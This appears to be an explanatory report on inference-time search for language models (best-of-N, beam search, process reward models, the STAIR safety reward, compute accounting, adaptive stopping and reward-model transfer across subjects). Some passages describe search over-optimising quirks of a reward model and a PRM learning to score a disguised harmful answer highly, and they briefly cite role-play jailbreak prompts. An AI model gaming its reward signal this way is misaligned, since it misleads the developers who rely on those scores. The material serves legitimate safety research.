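| Unsafe and detailed | −1 | 1 | −3 |

For the detailed harmful answer, S × H is −1 and 2S is −2, so the reward is −3. For the unhelpful refusal, S × H is also −1, but 2S is +2, so the reward is 1. If the formula just added S and H, both answers would get 0.

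The formula can be written as S × (H + 2). H + 2 is at least 1, so the reward always has the same sign as S, and any safe answer scores higher than any unsafe one. More helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one, since better instructions for a crime do more harm. When every answer is fully safe, the reward is H + 2, so the search looks for the most helpful answer. Zhang and colleagues proved that a family of formulas has the last two properties, and they chose the simplest one that also ranks every safe answer above every unsafe one.

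STAIR follows standard tree search, so the value of each step is the average reward of the final answers reached through it. In one of the published jailbreaks, the user tells the model to play a famous film-maker and asks how to make deepfake videos of public figures. Suppose one opening accepts the film as an ordinary project, and its continuations end in two sets of detailed instructions and one curt refusal. Its value is (−3 − 3 + 1) / 3, or about −1.7. Another opening points out the danger to the people in the videos, and all its continuations end in curt refusals, so its value is 1. The two values differ by about 2.7, even though neither opening contains any instructions.

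Zhang and colleagues used these trees both to retrain the policy model and to train the PRM. For the PRM, they paired partial answers to the same prompt that had the same number of steps and clearly different values. The two could have different openings, as candidates in a beam often do. They added pairs of complete answers so that the PRM could also compare answers with different numbers of steps, which best-of-N requires. The 70,000 pairs came from three rounds of tree search. The PRM itself starts as a copy of the final policy model with a new last layer, and training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss

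−log P(better preferred to worse)

where P is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for the two scores.

If the PRM scores the better partial answer half a point above the worse one, the loss is 0.47. If it scores the better one half a point below, the loss is 0.97, and training raises the better answer's score relative to the worse one's.

This loss depends on which partial answer is better but not on how much better it is. A pair with values of 3 and 1 has the same effect as a pair with values of 3 and −3, even though only the second pair includes an unsafe answer. The scores also have no natural zero, so a positive PRM score, unlike a positive reward, doesn't mean that the model rated the answer safe.

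The method needs no human ratings for the tree search, which makes it cheap to repeat. The drawback is that the same model writes the answers, rates them and serves as the starting point for the PRM. If that model fails to recognise a disguised request as dangerous, it may write a harmful answer, rate it safe and helpful, and so train the PRM to give high scores to the steps that led to that answer.

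### Why the search can drop the best opening

A misjudged step does more damage in beam search than in best-of-N, because beam search never returns to a partial answer it has dropped. It can also drop the best partial answer even when every score is exact.

Suppose, using STAIR's reward, that one opening commits to careful help with a borderline request. Of the answers that follow, 60% are safe and very helpful, with a reward of 3, and 40% reveal something dangerous, with a reward of −3, so the average is 0.6. Another opening always leads to a curt refusal, with a reward of 1. A PRM that has learned these averages perfectly ranks the refusal opening higher. Yet four continuations of the helpful opening would include at least one safe and very helpful answer 97% of the time, and the PRM could have picked it out in the next round.

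The average reward is the expected result if the policy model finishes the answer without further selection, but beam search will select again. With the rewards in this example, the helpful opening loses whenever more than a third of its continuations are unsafe. STAIR's tree search visits good branches more often than bad ones, which should raise the value of such openings somewhat. This example shows how a bias towards refusal could arise, but finding out how often it does would take an experiment.

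Rohatgi and colleagues constructed a more extreme case, in which each answer has 20 digits and each digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An answer that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. An answer that starts with 1 always gets 1/512. The average reward after an initial 0 is 1/1,024, half the reward after an initial 1, and these averages stay the same through the first ten digits. Beam search therefore eventually keeps only answers that start with 1, unless its width is more than 512, and ends with a reward of 1/512. A method that samples answers in proportion to their probability times their reward gets at least 1/3 on average. The width beam search needs to avoid this failure doubles with every two extra digits.

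A PRM that estimated the quality of the best ending reachable from a partial answer would solve this problem even with a beam width of 1. But PRMs are usually trained on the outcomes of sampled continuations, so they estimate the average quality of the possible endings.

Scoring errors can also accumulate over a long answer. Rohatgi and colleagues analysed step-by-step sampling with a scorer that slightly overrates every partial answer ending in one particular, harmless token. The method then picks that token a little too often at each step. If the scores have relative error ε and the answer has H steps, the error in the distribution of complete answers can grow like ε√H. This result is for sampling and doesn't carry over directly to beam search, which always keeps the highest-scoring partial answers.

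Their remedy is to let the method backtrack. At each step it either adds a token or deletes the last one, and deletion becomes more likely when the possible continuations score poorly compared with the current partial answer. If the scores of complete answers are exact and the errors in the other scores stay within a fixed factor, the method provably reaches the right distribution in time that grows only polynomially with length. The tests covered completing brackets and writing Python test cases, but not refusals. In them, the method mostly matched the intended distribution better than simpler sampling did, though it usually needed more computation.

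### When the scores are too high

A PRM for mathematics often gives a score between 0 and 1 that developers read as the probability of eventually reaching the right answer. Park and colleagues checked this by finishing partial solutions many times and counting the correct results. A leading open PRM overestimated the chance of success, especially on hard problems. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the average gap between predicted and actual success was 11 percentage points on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 51 points on problems from the harder AIME contest. After Park and colleagues retrained the PRM's output layer on measured success rates, the gap on AIME fell to 7 points.

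Scores that are too high don't necessarily harm beam search or best-of-N, since only their order matters for selection, but they become a problem when a system uses them to decide how many samples to draw. To have a 99% chance of at least one correct answer, a system needs two samples if each has a 90% chance of being correct, but 44 if each has a 10% chance. When Park and colleagues used the original PRM to set the number of samples, the system drew about one of the 64 allowed. Accuracy for the smallest Llama model was 23%, no better than without selection. With the recalibrated PRM, accuracy was 46%, close to the 48% the model reached with all 64 samples.

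The same problem would affect a safety rule such as "refuse if no partial answer scores above 0.5". STAIR's PRM has learned only to rank partial answers, so a developer would have to measure what a score of 0.5 means before relying on it.

Beam search can also be compared with best-of-N in the experiments on MATH500. Best-of-N drew 64 answers, and beam search kept eight partial solutions with eight successors each.

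| Policy model | One answer | Best-of-64 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 67.3% | 82.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 7B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 75.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% |

Beam search did better with the four ordinary models and worse with the two that write long chains of reasoning. For those two, a version that used recalibrated scores to limit the number of successors reached 85.4% and 87.4%, with less than 40% as many generations. Less searching may have helped because a long chain gives the search more chances to drop a good solution, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

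### When the candidates become too similar

In the laptop example, both partial answers that survived the second round came from opening A. This can easily happen even when the scores are random. Suppose two partial answers with different openings have four successors each. The chance that the two highest-scoring successors share an opening is 3 in 7. After three such rounds, the chance that all remaining candidates share an opening is 81%. This happens even sooner if the PRM tends to give higher scores to successors of one opening.

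Eight final answers with the same opening are less useful than eight independent ones, because a mistake in that opening affects them all. Rohatgi and colleagues also note that beam search does nothing to preserve diversity, since it selects only for high scores. A larger beam width delays the loss of diversity, but the policy model then has to generate more steps in every round.

### TreeBoN, a wide beam with best-of-N at the end

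TreeBoN, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines a very wide beam with best-of-N. In its standard form, the policy model writes the first quarter of 128 answers. After each quarter except the last, the search keeps the best 32 and the policy model writes four continuations of each, which brings the number back to 128. After the last quarter, an ordinary reward model picks one of the 128 complete answers, as in best-of-N. In total, the policy model writes as many tokens as in best-of-128.

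Ordinary reward models are unreliable on partial answers, so TreeBoN computes its intermediate scores from two versions of a language model, one before and one after direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each token contributes the logarithm of its probability after DPO divided by its probability before, with less weight for later tokens. A token therefore raises the score if DPO made it more likely and lowers the score if DPO made it less likely.

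GPT-4 preferred TreeBoN's answers to those of best-of-128 in roughly 60% to 65% of comparisons, using 100 open-ended prompts from each of several sets. The advantage nearly disappeared when Qiu and colleagues scored partial answers with the ordinary reward model instead, so the gain depended on better scores for partial answers, and the tree alone explains little of it. TreeBoN also benefits from a model already trained on human preferences, while plain best-of-N uses only the reward model.

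Qiu and colleagues also tried TreeBoN with a PRM for mathematics on GSM8K. With a limit of 192 tokens per answer, it raised accuracy from 43.7% to 51.0% for one of the two policy models. With 384 tokens, the same model scored 95.7% with TreeBoN and 97.3% with best-of-128, a difference within the variation between runs. They attribute the gain at 192 tokens to many ordinary samples never reaching a useful answer within that limit.

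## How is the extra cost measured, and what does counting generated steps leave out?

To compare best-of-N with beam search fairly, researchers give both the same budget, so they must decide how to measure it. Zhang and colleagues divide the number of steps the policy model generates by the number in one greedy answer, then take the base-2 logarithm. A value of zero means the model generated as many steps as one greedy answer has, and each additional unit doubles the number of steps.

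For an answer with five steps, best-of-8 generates eight full answers, or 40 steps. Beam search with a width of 2 and 4 successors generates eight steps in each of five rounds, also 40. Both methods generate eight times as many steps as greedy decoding, so both are at log₂ 8 = 3 on the scale.

A base-2 logarithmic scale makes large sampling budgets look small. Moving from 0 to 1 on the scale takes one extra answer, while moving from 6 to 7 takes 64. If quality rises in a straight line on this scale, each step brings the same gain but requires twice as many extra answers as the step before.

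### What the reward model has to read

The step count covers only what the policy model generates. The reward model also has to process the candidates, and the amount of processing can differ greatly between best-of-N sampling and beam search.

In best-of-8, the reward model reads each finished answer once, for a total of 40 steps. In beam search, the PRM reads eight one-step answers after the first round, eight two-step answers after the second, and so on. If it starts from the beginning each time, it reads

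8 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 120 steps

A cache can prevent the rereading by storing the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed. The PRM then processes only the eight new steps in each round, or 40 in all.

Researchers combine the computation for reading and writing into one figure by estimating floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the common approximation that a model with P parameters needs 2 × P × T operations to process T tokens, whether it is reading or writing them. STAIR's PRM is about as large as its policy model, so the PRM needs about as much arithmetic to read a step as the policy model needs to write it.

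| Five-step answer, PRM as large as the policy model | Best-of-8 | Beam search, width 2, 4 successors |
|---|---|---|
| Steps written | 40 | 40 |
| Steps read, with caching | 40 | 40 |
| Steps read, without caching | 40 | 120 |
| Rounds of scoring | 1 | 5 |
| Total arithmetic in greedy answers, with caching | 16 | 16 |
| Total arithmetic in greedy answers, without caching | 16 | 32 |

On a logarithmic scale of arithmetic, best-of-8 would therefore be at 4 instead of 3, and beam search without caching would be at 5. For an answer with L steps, the PRM reads (L + 1)/2 times as much in beam search without caching as in best-of-N. That is 1.5 times as much for a refusal with two steps (one block of reasoning and a final answer) and 10.5 times as much for a proof with 20 lines. These figures also leave out the prompt, which the PRM would reread every time, and a jailbreak prompt can be much longer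 than the refusal.

Scoring takes much less arithmetic when the reward model is small. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) reports that scoring 32 solutions took only 2.0% of the arithmetic needed to write them. By the formula above, a share that low requires a reward model far smaller than the policy model, or one that reads only part of each solution. The same paper tested Heimdall, a verifier that writes out an assessment of each solution before giving a verdict. One pass over the 32 solutions took over 50% more arithmetic than writing them had. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* uses two 7-billion-parameter verifiers that differ only in their last 4 of 28 layers. Sharing the other 24 would reduce their combined arithmetic from that of a 14-billion-parameter model to about that of an 8-billion-parameter model. This is an estimate, since the paper's implementation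 did not share the layers.

However, the same amount of arithmetic can take different amounts of time. A model writes one token after another but can read a whole answer in a single pass, which uses the hardware much more efficiently. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), which did not log exact times, estimates that writing 92,160 answers to mathematics problems took 48 to 60 GPU-hours and that scoring them with a 7-billion-parameter PRM took 4 to 6. So a PRM as large as STAIR's could double the arithmetic but increase machine time by much less, at least when it scores only finished answers.

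Researchers also disagree about how to count the computation used for scoring. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) counts four operations per parameter for the reward model instead of two, to allow for the overhead of calling it. Two papers can therefore report different amounts of computation for the same search.

### Steps of different lengths

In one jailbreak example from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks for code for a social media bot that takes controversial positions. The model writes about 120 words of reasoning and then a nine-word refusal. The reasoning and the refusal each count as one step. If the PRM gives longer reasoning higher scores, beam search will write more text than best-of-N for the same number of steps, and the chart won't show the extra text.

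The number of steps also varies between answers to the same question. If the greedy answer has two steps and the sampled answers average three, best-of-8 generates 24 steps, 12 times as many as greedy decoding. Labeling best-of-8 as "8" times the steps is exact only when the sampled answers are, on average, as long as the greedy one.

Counting tokens solves both problems, and any system that runs a language model can record them.

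### Waiting for the slowest step

Best-of-N can generate all its candidates at the same time because none depends on the others. Beam search can generate its eight successors in parallel too, but the next round can't start until the slowest one is finished and the PRM has scored all eight.

Suppose each step takes either one second or three, with equal probability, and scoring takes one second. A single five-step answer takes ten seconds on average. Best-of-8 takes about 14 seconds, with 13 for the slowest of the eight answers and one for scoring. Beam search takes about 20 seconds because nearly every round includes a three-second step and every round ends with scoring.

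Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, measured token use and waiting time on mathematics problems with a single GPU. Beam search was the most accurate method, but it used far more tokens and time than best-of-N or a majority vote. Their PRM had 7 billion parameters and their policy model only 1.5 billion, which makes frequent scoring unusually slow. With STAIR, whose two models are the same size, the gap in waiting time would probably be smaller.

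They then built a system that chooses a method for each question by maximising

accuracy − λ_T × tokens − λ_L × seconds

where the two λ values are the prices that a developer puts on tokens and on time. A small neural network predicts the accuracy of each method from the question, and averages from earlier runs supply the costs. With no price on tokens, the system reached nearly 50% accuracy at about 40 seconds per question. As the prices rose, it moved from beam search to lighter methods and smaller values of N. Applying this to letters or refusals would require a substitute for the accuracy term, and a reward model's score would bring back the problem of over-optimisation.

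Beam search can also score less often. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, let the search score only after every g steps. Between scorings, only the K surviving answers grow, and each splits into M alternatives one step before the next scoring. For an answer of L steps, the search costs roughly

steps written = K × (g − 1 + M) × L/g

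candidates scored = K × M × L/g

For a ten-step answer, beam search with a width of 2 and 4 successors per beam generates 80 steps and scores 80 candidates if it scores after every step. If it scores after every second step, it generates 50 steps and scores 40 candidates. Chen and colleagues describe g = L, where scoring happens only after the last step, as equivalent to best-of-N. But their formula then gives only 26 generated steps, compared with 80 for best-of-8, so it describes a much smaller search.

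Many of the scores were redundant. With one process reward model (PRM), over half of them changed by less than 1% of the score range across two steps. On MATH500, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached about 88% accuracy when the search scored every third step. Scoring every step took about four times as much arithmetic and reached 87.5%. A weaker general-purpose model did best when the search scored every step. STAIR has less to gain from scoring less often, because its steps are long and it already has few points to score.

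### Which unit suits which decision

Counting generated steps also leaves out memory. The policy model and the PRM usually both have to stay loaded. Two models with 8 billion parameters each, stored at two bytes per parameter, take up 32 gigabytes before processing any text. Each candidate then needs its own cache. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) points out that candidates can share the cached prompt, and that generating two in one batch adds only a little waiting time. It also notes that the reward model can run at the same time as the content filters that most services already use.

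These savings stop once the hardware cannot run all the candidates at once. Some then have to wait for others to finish, and best-of-N loses much of its speed advantage.

| Unit | Decision it suits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Generated steps | Which search to use with one policy model and one step format | Step length, scoring, waiting |
| Tokens written | How much to spend on a rented policy model | Scoring, waiting |
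| Floating-point operations | Whether a small model with search is better value than a large one without | How efficiently the hardware runs them |
| Reward-model calls | How often to score, and whether to use an expensive judge | Length of the text in each call |
| Memory | Which hardware to use and how many candidates to run at once | Time, total work |
| Waiting time | Whether to use search in a live conversation | Total work, since parallel candidates add little delay |

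The fairest way to compare best-of-N with beam search on safety is to measure both operations and waiting time. Counting only generated steps favours beam search because it leaves out the extra rounds of scoring.

### Stopping when the next answer isn't worth its price

With a fixed N, the system generates the same number of answers for every prompt, even if the second is already excellent. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) let the system generate answers one at a time and decide after each whether to continue. They model this as a version of Pandora's box, a problem from economics in which a searcher pays to open boxes with unknown rewards and may keep only the best.

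If each answer costs c and the values of possible answers are known, the best rule is to stop as soon as an answer reaches a threshold τ, which solves

E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c

Here v is the value of a new answer. At the threshold, the expected improvement from one more draw equals c, the amount subtracted for each draw. If an answer's value is its percentile, from 0 to 1, the threshold is 1 − √(2c). With c = 0.005, the system stops at the first answer in the top tenth. On average, this takes ten draws and the chosen answer is at the 95th percentile. Best-of-N needs 19 draws to do as well, so the stopping rule saves 47% of the draws. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) shows that the saving on this scale approaches one half as N grows but never reaches it.

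Nobody knows the reward distribution in advance, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate it from the answers drawn so far, by fitting an exponential curve to the upper half of the rewards after a transformation. They calculate an upper confidence bound on τ and stop drawing answers when the best answer's reward passes it. Using an upper bound makes the system more likely to draw too many answers than too few.

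Reward scores also differ in scale from prompt to prompt. Kalayci and colleagues therefore convert each score v into an "acceptance rate":

min(2e^v / (e^v + e^κ), 1)

where κ is an estimate of the score at the prompt's 99th percentile. An answer that scores κ or more gets 1, and an answer one point below it gets 0.54.

The test of the adaptive method used 200 prompts from two datasets of general instructions and conversations, with four policy models and two reward models. For each combination, 960 answers were generated and replayed in 100 random orders. At target acceptance rates of 0.75 or more, the adaptive method needed 15% to 35% fewer answers than a fixed N to reach the same quality, with the largest reductions at the strictest targets.

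"Equal quality" means only an equal score from the reward model that chose the answer. The benchmark κ is also relative to each prompt. If a jailbreak makes nearly every answer unsafe, even an answer at the 99th percentile may be unsafe, and the system could stop early and accept a harmful answer. A safety application would also need an absolute standard.

### Stopping when waiting is expensive

Drawing ten answers in sequence takes about ten times as long as drawing them in parallel. Jacobson and colleagues argue that this is usually too slow for live services, so they limit the system to two batches. The best score in the first batch and the time taken determine whether the system draws a second batch and how large it is.

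If the best answer so far is at percentile u, a second batch of N answers is expected to raise the percentile by

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

The system subtracts penalties for the number of answers and the predicted wait from each possible batch's expected gain. It draws the batch with the highest result, or stops if no result is above zero. Suppose the first batch's best answer is at the 90th percentile, and the penalties are 0.001 per extra answer and 0.005 per second. If batch size doesn't affect the wait, the best second batch has 27 answers. Its expected gain is 0.066, and subtracting 0.027 for the answers leaves 0.039. The second batch is therefore worthwhile only if it will take less than about eight seconds. A slow first batch suggests that the server is busy and the second batch will also be slow, so the system stops sooner.

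Jacobson and colleagues ran the evaluation as a simulation, using 960 existing scores per prompt from 24 combinations of policy model, reward model and prompt set. They drew the waiting times from a distribution with a base average of five seconds. The table shows how much the total cost fell at the same quality as best-of-40, with waiting time converted into an equivalent number of answers.

| How waiting time depends on batch size | One second costs as much as 10 answers | One second costs as much as 100 answers |
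|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Half of it is proportional | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Fully proportional | 14.0% | 28.2% |

When waiting time was not penalized, the saving was 10.1%. It would have been 25.0% if the system had known the true percentiles, so much of the potential gain is lost in estimating how good the first batch was.

Jacobson and colleagues expect a typical server to fall between the extremes, where the table shows a saving of 2.6%. Even that figure assumes that waiting times vary widely and that the first batch predicts the second batch's time as well as possible. They also disclose that AI tools wrote most of the simulation code and that they did not review all of it line by line. The method has not yet been tested on a real server, so the 28% figure is better read as a best case than as a forecast.

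The method also searches less when the server is busy. A letter drafted at peak times will be slightly worse. The system would also have fewer candidate answers to choose from when responding to a jailbreak, so a developer might want to set a minimum number of candidates for risky prompts.

### When is it cheaper to train the gain in?

Search costs something on every prompt, whereas training costs a lot once and then nothing extra per answer, unless the trained model writes longer ones. Training becomes cheaper when

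number of prompts > cost of training / extra cost of search per prompt

provided that both bring the same gain. Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. On StrongReject, their Llama model's goodness score rose from 0.41 to 0.65 after fine-tuning on structured reasoning and to 0.88 after three rounds of training on its own search trees. Beam search then raised it to 0.94. The three rounds of training added 0.04, 0.10 and 0.08, so a typical round did at least as much for safety as the whole search did. On AlpacaEval, a round added between 1.8 and 3.3 points, and search added just over 3.

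A round of training used about 11,000 prompts with 200 iterations of tree search each, or 2.2 million iterations, each of which finishes and rates one answer. If an iteration takes about as much compute as two ordinary answers, a round takes as much as 4.4 million answers. Search at 3 on the step scale takes as much compute as 15 extra answers per prompt, including scoring, even with caching. After about 300,000 prompts, search would therefore have used as much extra compute as another round of training.

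This estimate leaves out the alternative steps sampled during the tree search and the weight updates. If training actually took ten times as much compute, the break-even point would be 3 million prompts, which a popular service would still pass quickly. The weaker assumption is that a fourth round would bring a similar gain. Zhang and colleagues stopped after three and did not train the model on the answers that beam search selected, so their results don't show how much of the last 0.06 could come from training. Choosing search doesn't avoid the compute needed to build the trees either, because STAIR's PRM was also trained on them.

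Search is still the better choice for a company that rents its model, handles few prompts or needs to respond to a new jailbreak before it can retrain. Training can change behaviour the developer wanted to keep. The Llama model's score on a test of privacy awareness fell from 0.80 to 0.74 between the first and third rounds. Search doesn't change the weights, and a developer can switch it on for selected prompts. If a filter that uses little compute sends only one prompt in a hundred to the search, the break-even point rises from 300,000 prompts to 30 million.

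## How far do the gains in mathematics and coding carry to other subjects with checkable answers?

Most of the evidence on how much search improves answers, and so on whether it is worth the extra compute, comes from mathematics. Researchers who report that the gains transfer to another subject can mean different things. The search procedure may transfer, so that writing several answers and selecting one still beats writing a single answer. The reward model may transfer, so that a PRM trained on algebra can also score legal arguments. Or the size of the gain may transfer, so that a search that adds five points in mathematics adds about five points elsewhere.

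Zhang and colleagues took only the search procedure from mathematics. They trained a new PRM on safety and helpfulness data, so we can't tell from their results whether a mathematics PRM would score good refusals highly. Exams in law, medicine or philosophy have answer keys, so they allow a cleaner test of all three kinds of transfer.

### The baseline in mathematics

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared best-of-N and beam search in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, a starting point for many later papers. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2, which is now several generations old, to answer 500 competition problems from the high-school benchmark MATH. Both methods had equal budgets of up to 256 answers per problem. To measure difficulty, they had the model attempt each problem 2,048 times and sorted the problems into five levels by its success rate.

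Overall, beam search clearly beat best-of-N with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. On the two easiest difficulty levels, beam search got worse as the budget increased, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth levels, beam search stayed ahead. On the hardest level, neither method made much progress.

Snell and colleagues attribute the decline on easy problems to over-optimisation. The policy model already solves most of these problems, so a stronger search mainly amplifies the effect of quirks in the PRM's scoring. Some of the selected solutions ended in repeated steps with no content, and others were only one or two steps long. Lookahead search, which continues each partial answer for up to three more steps before scoring it, generally did worst at an equal budget, even though its scores should have been more accurate.

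Picking the better method for each difficulty level came close to the accuracy of best-of-64 with only 16 answers. This is the source of the often repeated claim that adaptive search needs a quarter of the compute. However, that figure leaves out the 2,048 answers used to estimate each problem's difficulty, as the paper acknowledges. An estimate that uses less compute might work as well, but the experiment doesn't test one.

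In the same study, the small model with search or revision often beat a model about 14 times its size on easy and intermediate problems at equal total compute. On the hardest problems, training the larger model was a better use of the compute.

Later studies also found that no method is best everywhere, but their results differ on where each one wins. In tests of OpenR, an open-source framework for this kind of search, best-of-N did better at small budgets, where Snell and colleagues had found beam search ahead. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, used newer Qwen2.5 models and found that as the number of generated answers grew, beam search outperformed best-of-N, and Monte Carlo tree search outperformed both. When they compared the methods at equal time instead, best-of-N led at first and tree search later overtook it. Park and colleagues found that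 the best method depended on whether the policy model writes long chains of reasoning.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. It reports that the best method depends on the combination of policy model, PRM and problem difficulty, so a developer can't simply copy the winning method from another paper, even within mathematics. With a method chosen to suit all three, a 1-billion-parameter model outscored a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500.

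### Why mathematics suits search

An answer key makes partial solutions easy to label. Each line of working can also be right or wrong by itself, so a process reward model (PRM) can score every step for correctness.

Another way to choose among the samples is majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and needs no reward model. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose two solutions end in 12, with scores of 0.5 and 0.4, and a third ends in 15, with a score of 0.8. Plain best-of-N returns 15. Majority voting returns 12, and so does weighted voting, because the scores for 12 add up to 0.9 and 15 has only 0.8.

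Snell and colleagues used the weighted vote throughout their comparison, even for what they call best-of-N. This vote gives some protection against the winner's curse, since one overrated solution can't decide the result unless its lead is large. A system that writes letters of apology doesn't get this protection, because the letters have no shared final answer to count.

Majority voting is also the right baseline for a reward model, because an improvement over a single answer combines the benefits of having more samples and judging them well. If a reward model can't beat a majority vote among the same samples, scoring them adds computation without improving the results.

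Even within mathematics, a trained reward model doesn't always transfer. Snell and colleagues first trained a PRM on PRM800K, a public set of human judgements on solution steps written by GPT-4. The PRM was so easy to exploit that even best-of-N sampling did so. They suspected that PaLM 2's solutions looked too different from GPT-4's, so they trained another PRM on PaLM 2's own attempts. Others have since used PRM800K successfully with different policy models. This suggests that a reward model may work on some models' mathematical solutions but not on others'.

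### From mathematics to code

Code can be checked, like mathematics, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained two PRMs from the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one on mathematics solutions and one on programming solutions. Each PRM chose one of eight programs from a Qwen coding model, or one of four from QwQ-32B-Preview, which reasons at length before answering. The table gives average accuracy over four coding benchmarks.

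| Model that wrote the programs | One program | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

On average, the mathematics PRM did at least as well as the one trained on code. It did better in eight of the twelve comparisons behind these averages, equally well in two and worse in two. This is the best evidence that a trained reward model, and not only the search procedure, can transfer from one subject to another.

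The size of the gain is less stable. The mathematics PRM added 4.7 points over a majority vote for the weakest policy model but only 1.1 for QwQ. On one benchmark, BigCodeBench, QwQ scored slightly lower with either PRM than with a single program. The PRMs had only four QwQ programs to choose from, so part of the difference may come from the smaller N.

The result also doesn't show that training on mathematics prepares a PRM to judge code as well as training on code does. For the mathematics data, Chen, Wang and colleagues combined two public sets and kept only steps where several language models agreed on where the error was. They say a language model annotated the code data but mention no such filtering. Cleaner labels may have made up for the less relevant subject. The underlying Qwen2.5 model had presumably also read a lot of code before either PRM was built on it.

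To see what a mathematics process reward model (PRM) was rewarding, one study compared which weights of a reference model respond most strongly to each answer. By this measure, the mathematics answers that the PRM selected resembled the programs it selected (30.95) more than the unselected answers resembled the unselected programs (26.75). In one example, a response that went back over its own reasoning received a higher score. A PRM that has learned to reward careful work in general would be useful in many subjects. But it might also reward work that only looks careful, and the similarity measure can't distinguish that from work that is careful.

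The judge in this experiment, a 72-billion-parameter PRM, needs about ten times as much arithmetic to read a program as a 7-billion-parameter model needs to write it. With the arithmetic used to score eight programs, the small model could have written about 80 more.

### From mathematics to law, philosophy and biology

The transfer mostly fails in subjects that depend less on calculation. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six mathematics PRMs on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, using about 150 questions per subject. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 solutions to each question, and a vote chose among them, with each solution weighted by its lowest step score. They then trained their own PRM, VersaPRM, on all 14 subjects. The table compares it with the mathematics PRM that had the highest overall score.

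| Subject | Majority vote | Gain with a mathematics PRM | Gain with VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +4.8 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +2.0 | +7.5 |
| Computer science | 55.8% | +0.3 | +2.8 |
| Biology | 75.4% | +0.3 | +4.6 |
| Law | 35.9% | +0.4 | +7.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | +0.3 | +4.3 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| All 14 subjects | 57.2% | +1.0 | +4.1 |

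With 150 questions, each question is worth about 0.7 points, so gains of 0.2 or 0.4 points in one subject are negligible. Gains were larger in physics and chemistry, which involve a lot of calculation, but not in computer science, although a different and much larger mathematics PRM had been good at choosing between programs. Multiple-choice questions about computing may depend more on knowing the right fact than on following a chain of logic, in which case a mathematics PRM would help little.

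A weighted vote also hides the weakness of a poor PRM. If the PRM gives every solution nearly the same score, the weighted vote turns into an ordinary majority vote and performs just as well as one. Best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score, even if the differences between scores are noise. When Zeng and colleagues switched to best-of-N, the existing mathematics PRMs failed to beat majority voting even in the group of subjects closest to mathematics, while VersaPRM beat it in every group. The best-of-N result is more relevant for answers that can't be put to a vote.

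VersaPRM started from a PRM for mathematics. For the new training data, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 solutions to each of 5,750 questions, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama marked the first bad step, if any, in each solution. Zeng and colleagues also trained one PRM on only the mathematics questions and another on a mixed set of the same size, to check that the variety of subjects mattered and not just familiarity with the benchmark's format. The PRM trained on the mixed set did better in other subjects and slightly better in mathematics.

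The underlying model also mattered. A version built on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics did worse than the one built on Llama, and Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the Qwen model's limited general knowledge. This is plausible, because a judge model without legal knowledge may detect a contradiction in a legal argument but can't detect that the argument relies on a rule that doesn't exist.

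The search methods also carried over to other subjects. Across the 14 subjects combined, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search both beat majority voting, and both did better with VersaPRM than with a mathematics PRM. VersaPRM also slightly improved on majority voting for law questions when the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Zeng and colleagues call the law result preliminary, since it covers one subject and 16 solutions per question.

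VersaPRM was trained on other questions from the same benchmark, in all 14 subjects on which it was tested. Its gains therefore show that retraining works. They don't show how well it would do in a subject it wasn't trained on, which matters more to anyone hoping that a single reward model will cover everything users ask about.

### Does it still help to score every step?

Zeng and colleagues assumed that a PRM was the right kind of reward model and studied only what to train it on. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) questioned that assumption in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, which compares four kinds of reward model under a common protocol. Two are discriminative, meaning they output a score directly. The other two are generative. They write an assessment of the solution and then a verdict, and the score is the probability of the word "Yes", averaged over 10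 or 16 assessments.

| Reward model | Selecting mathematics solutions | Selecting across 14 subjects |
|---|---|---|
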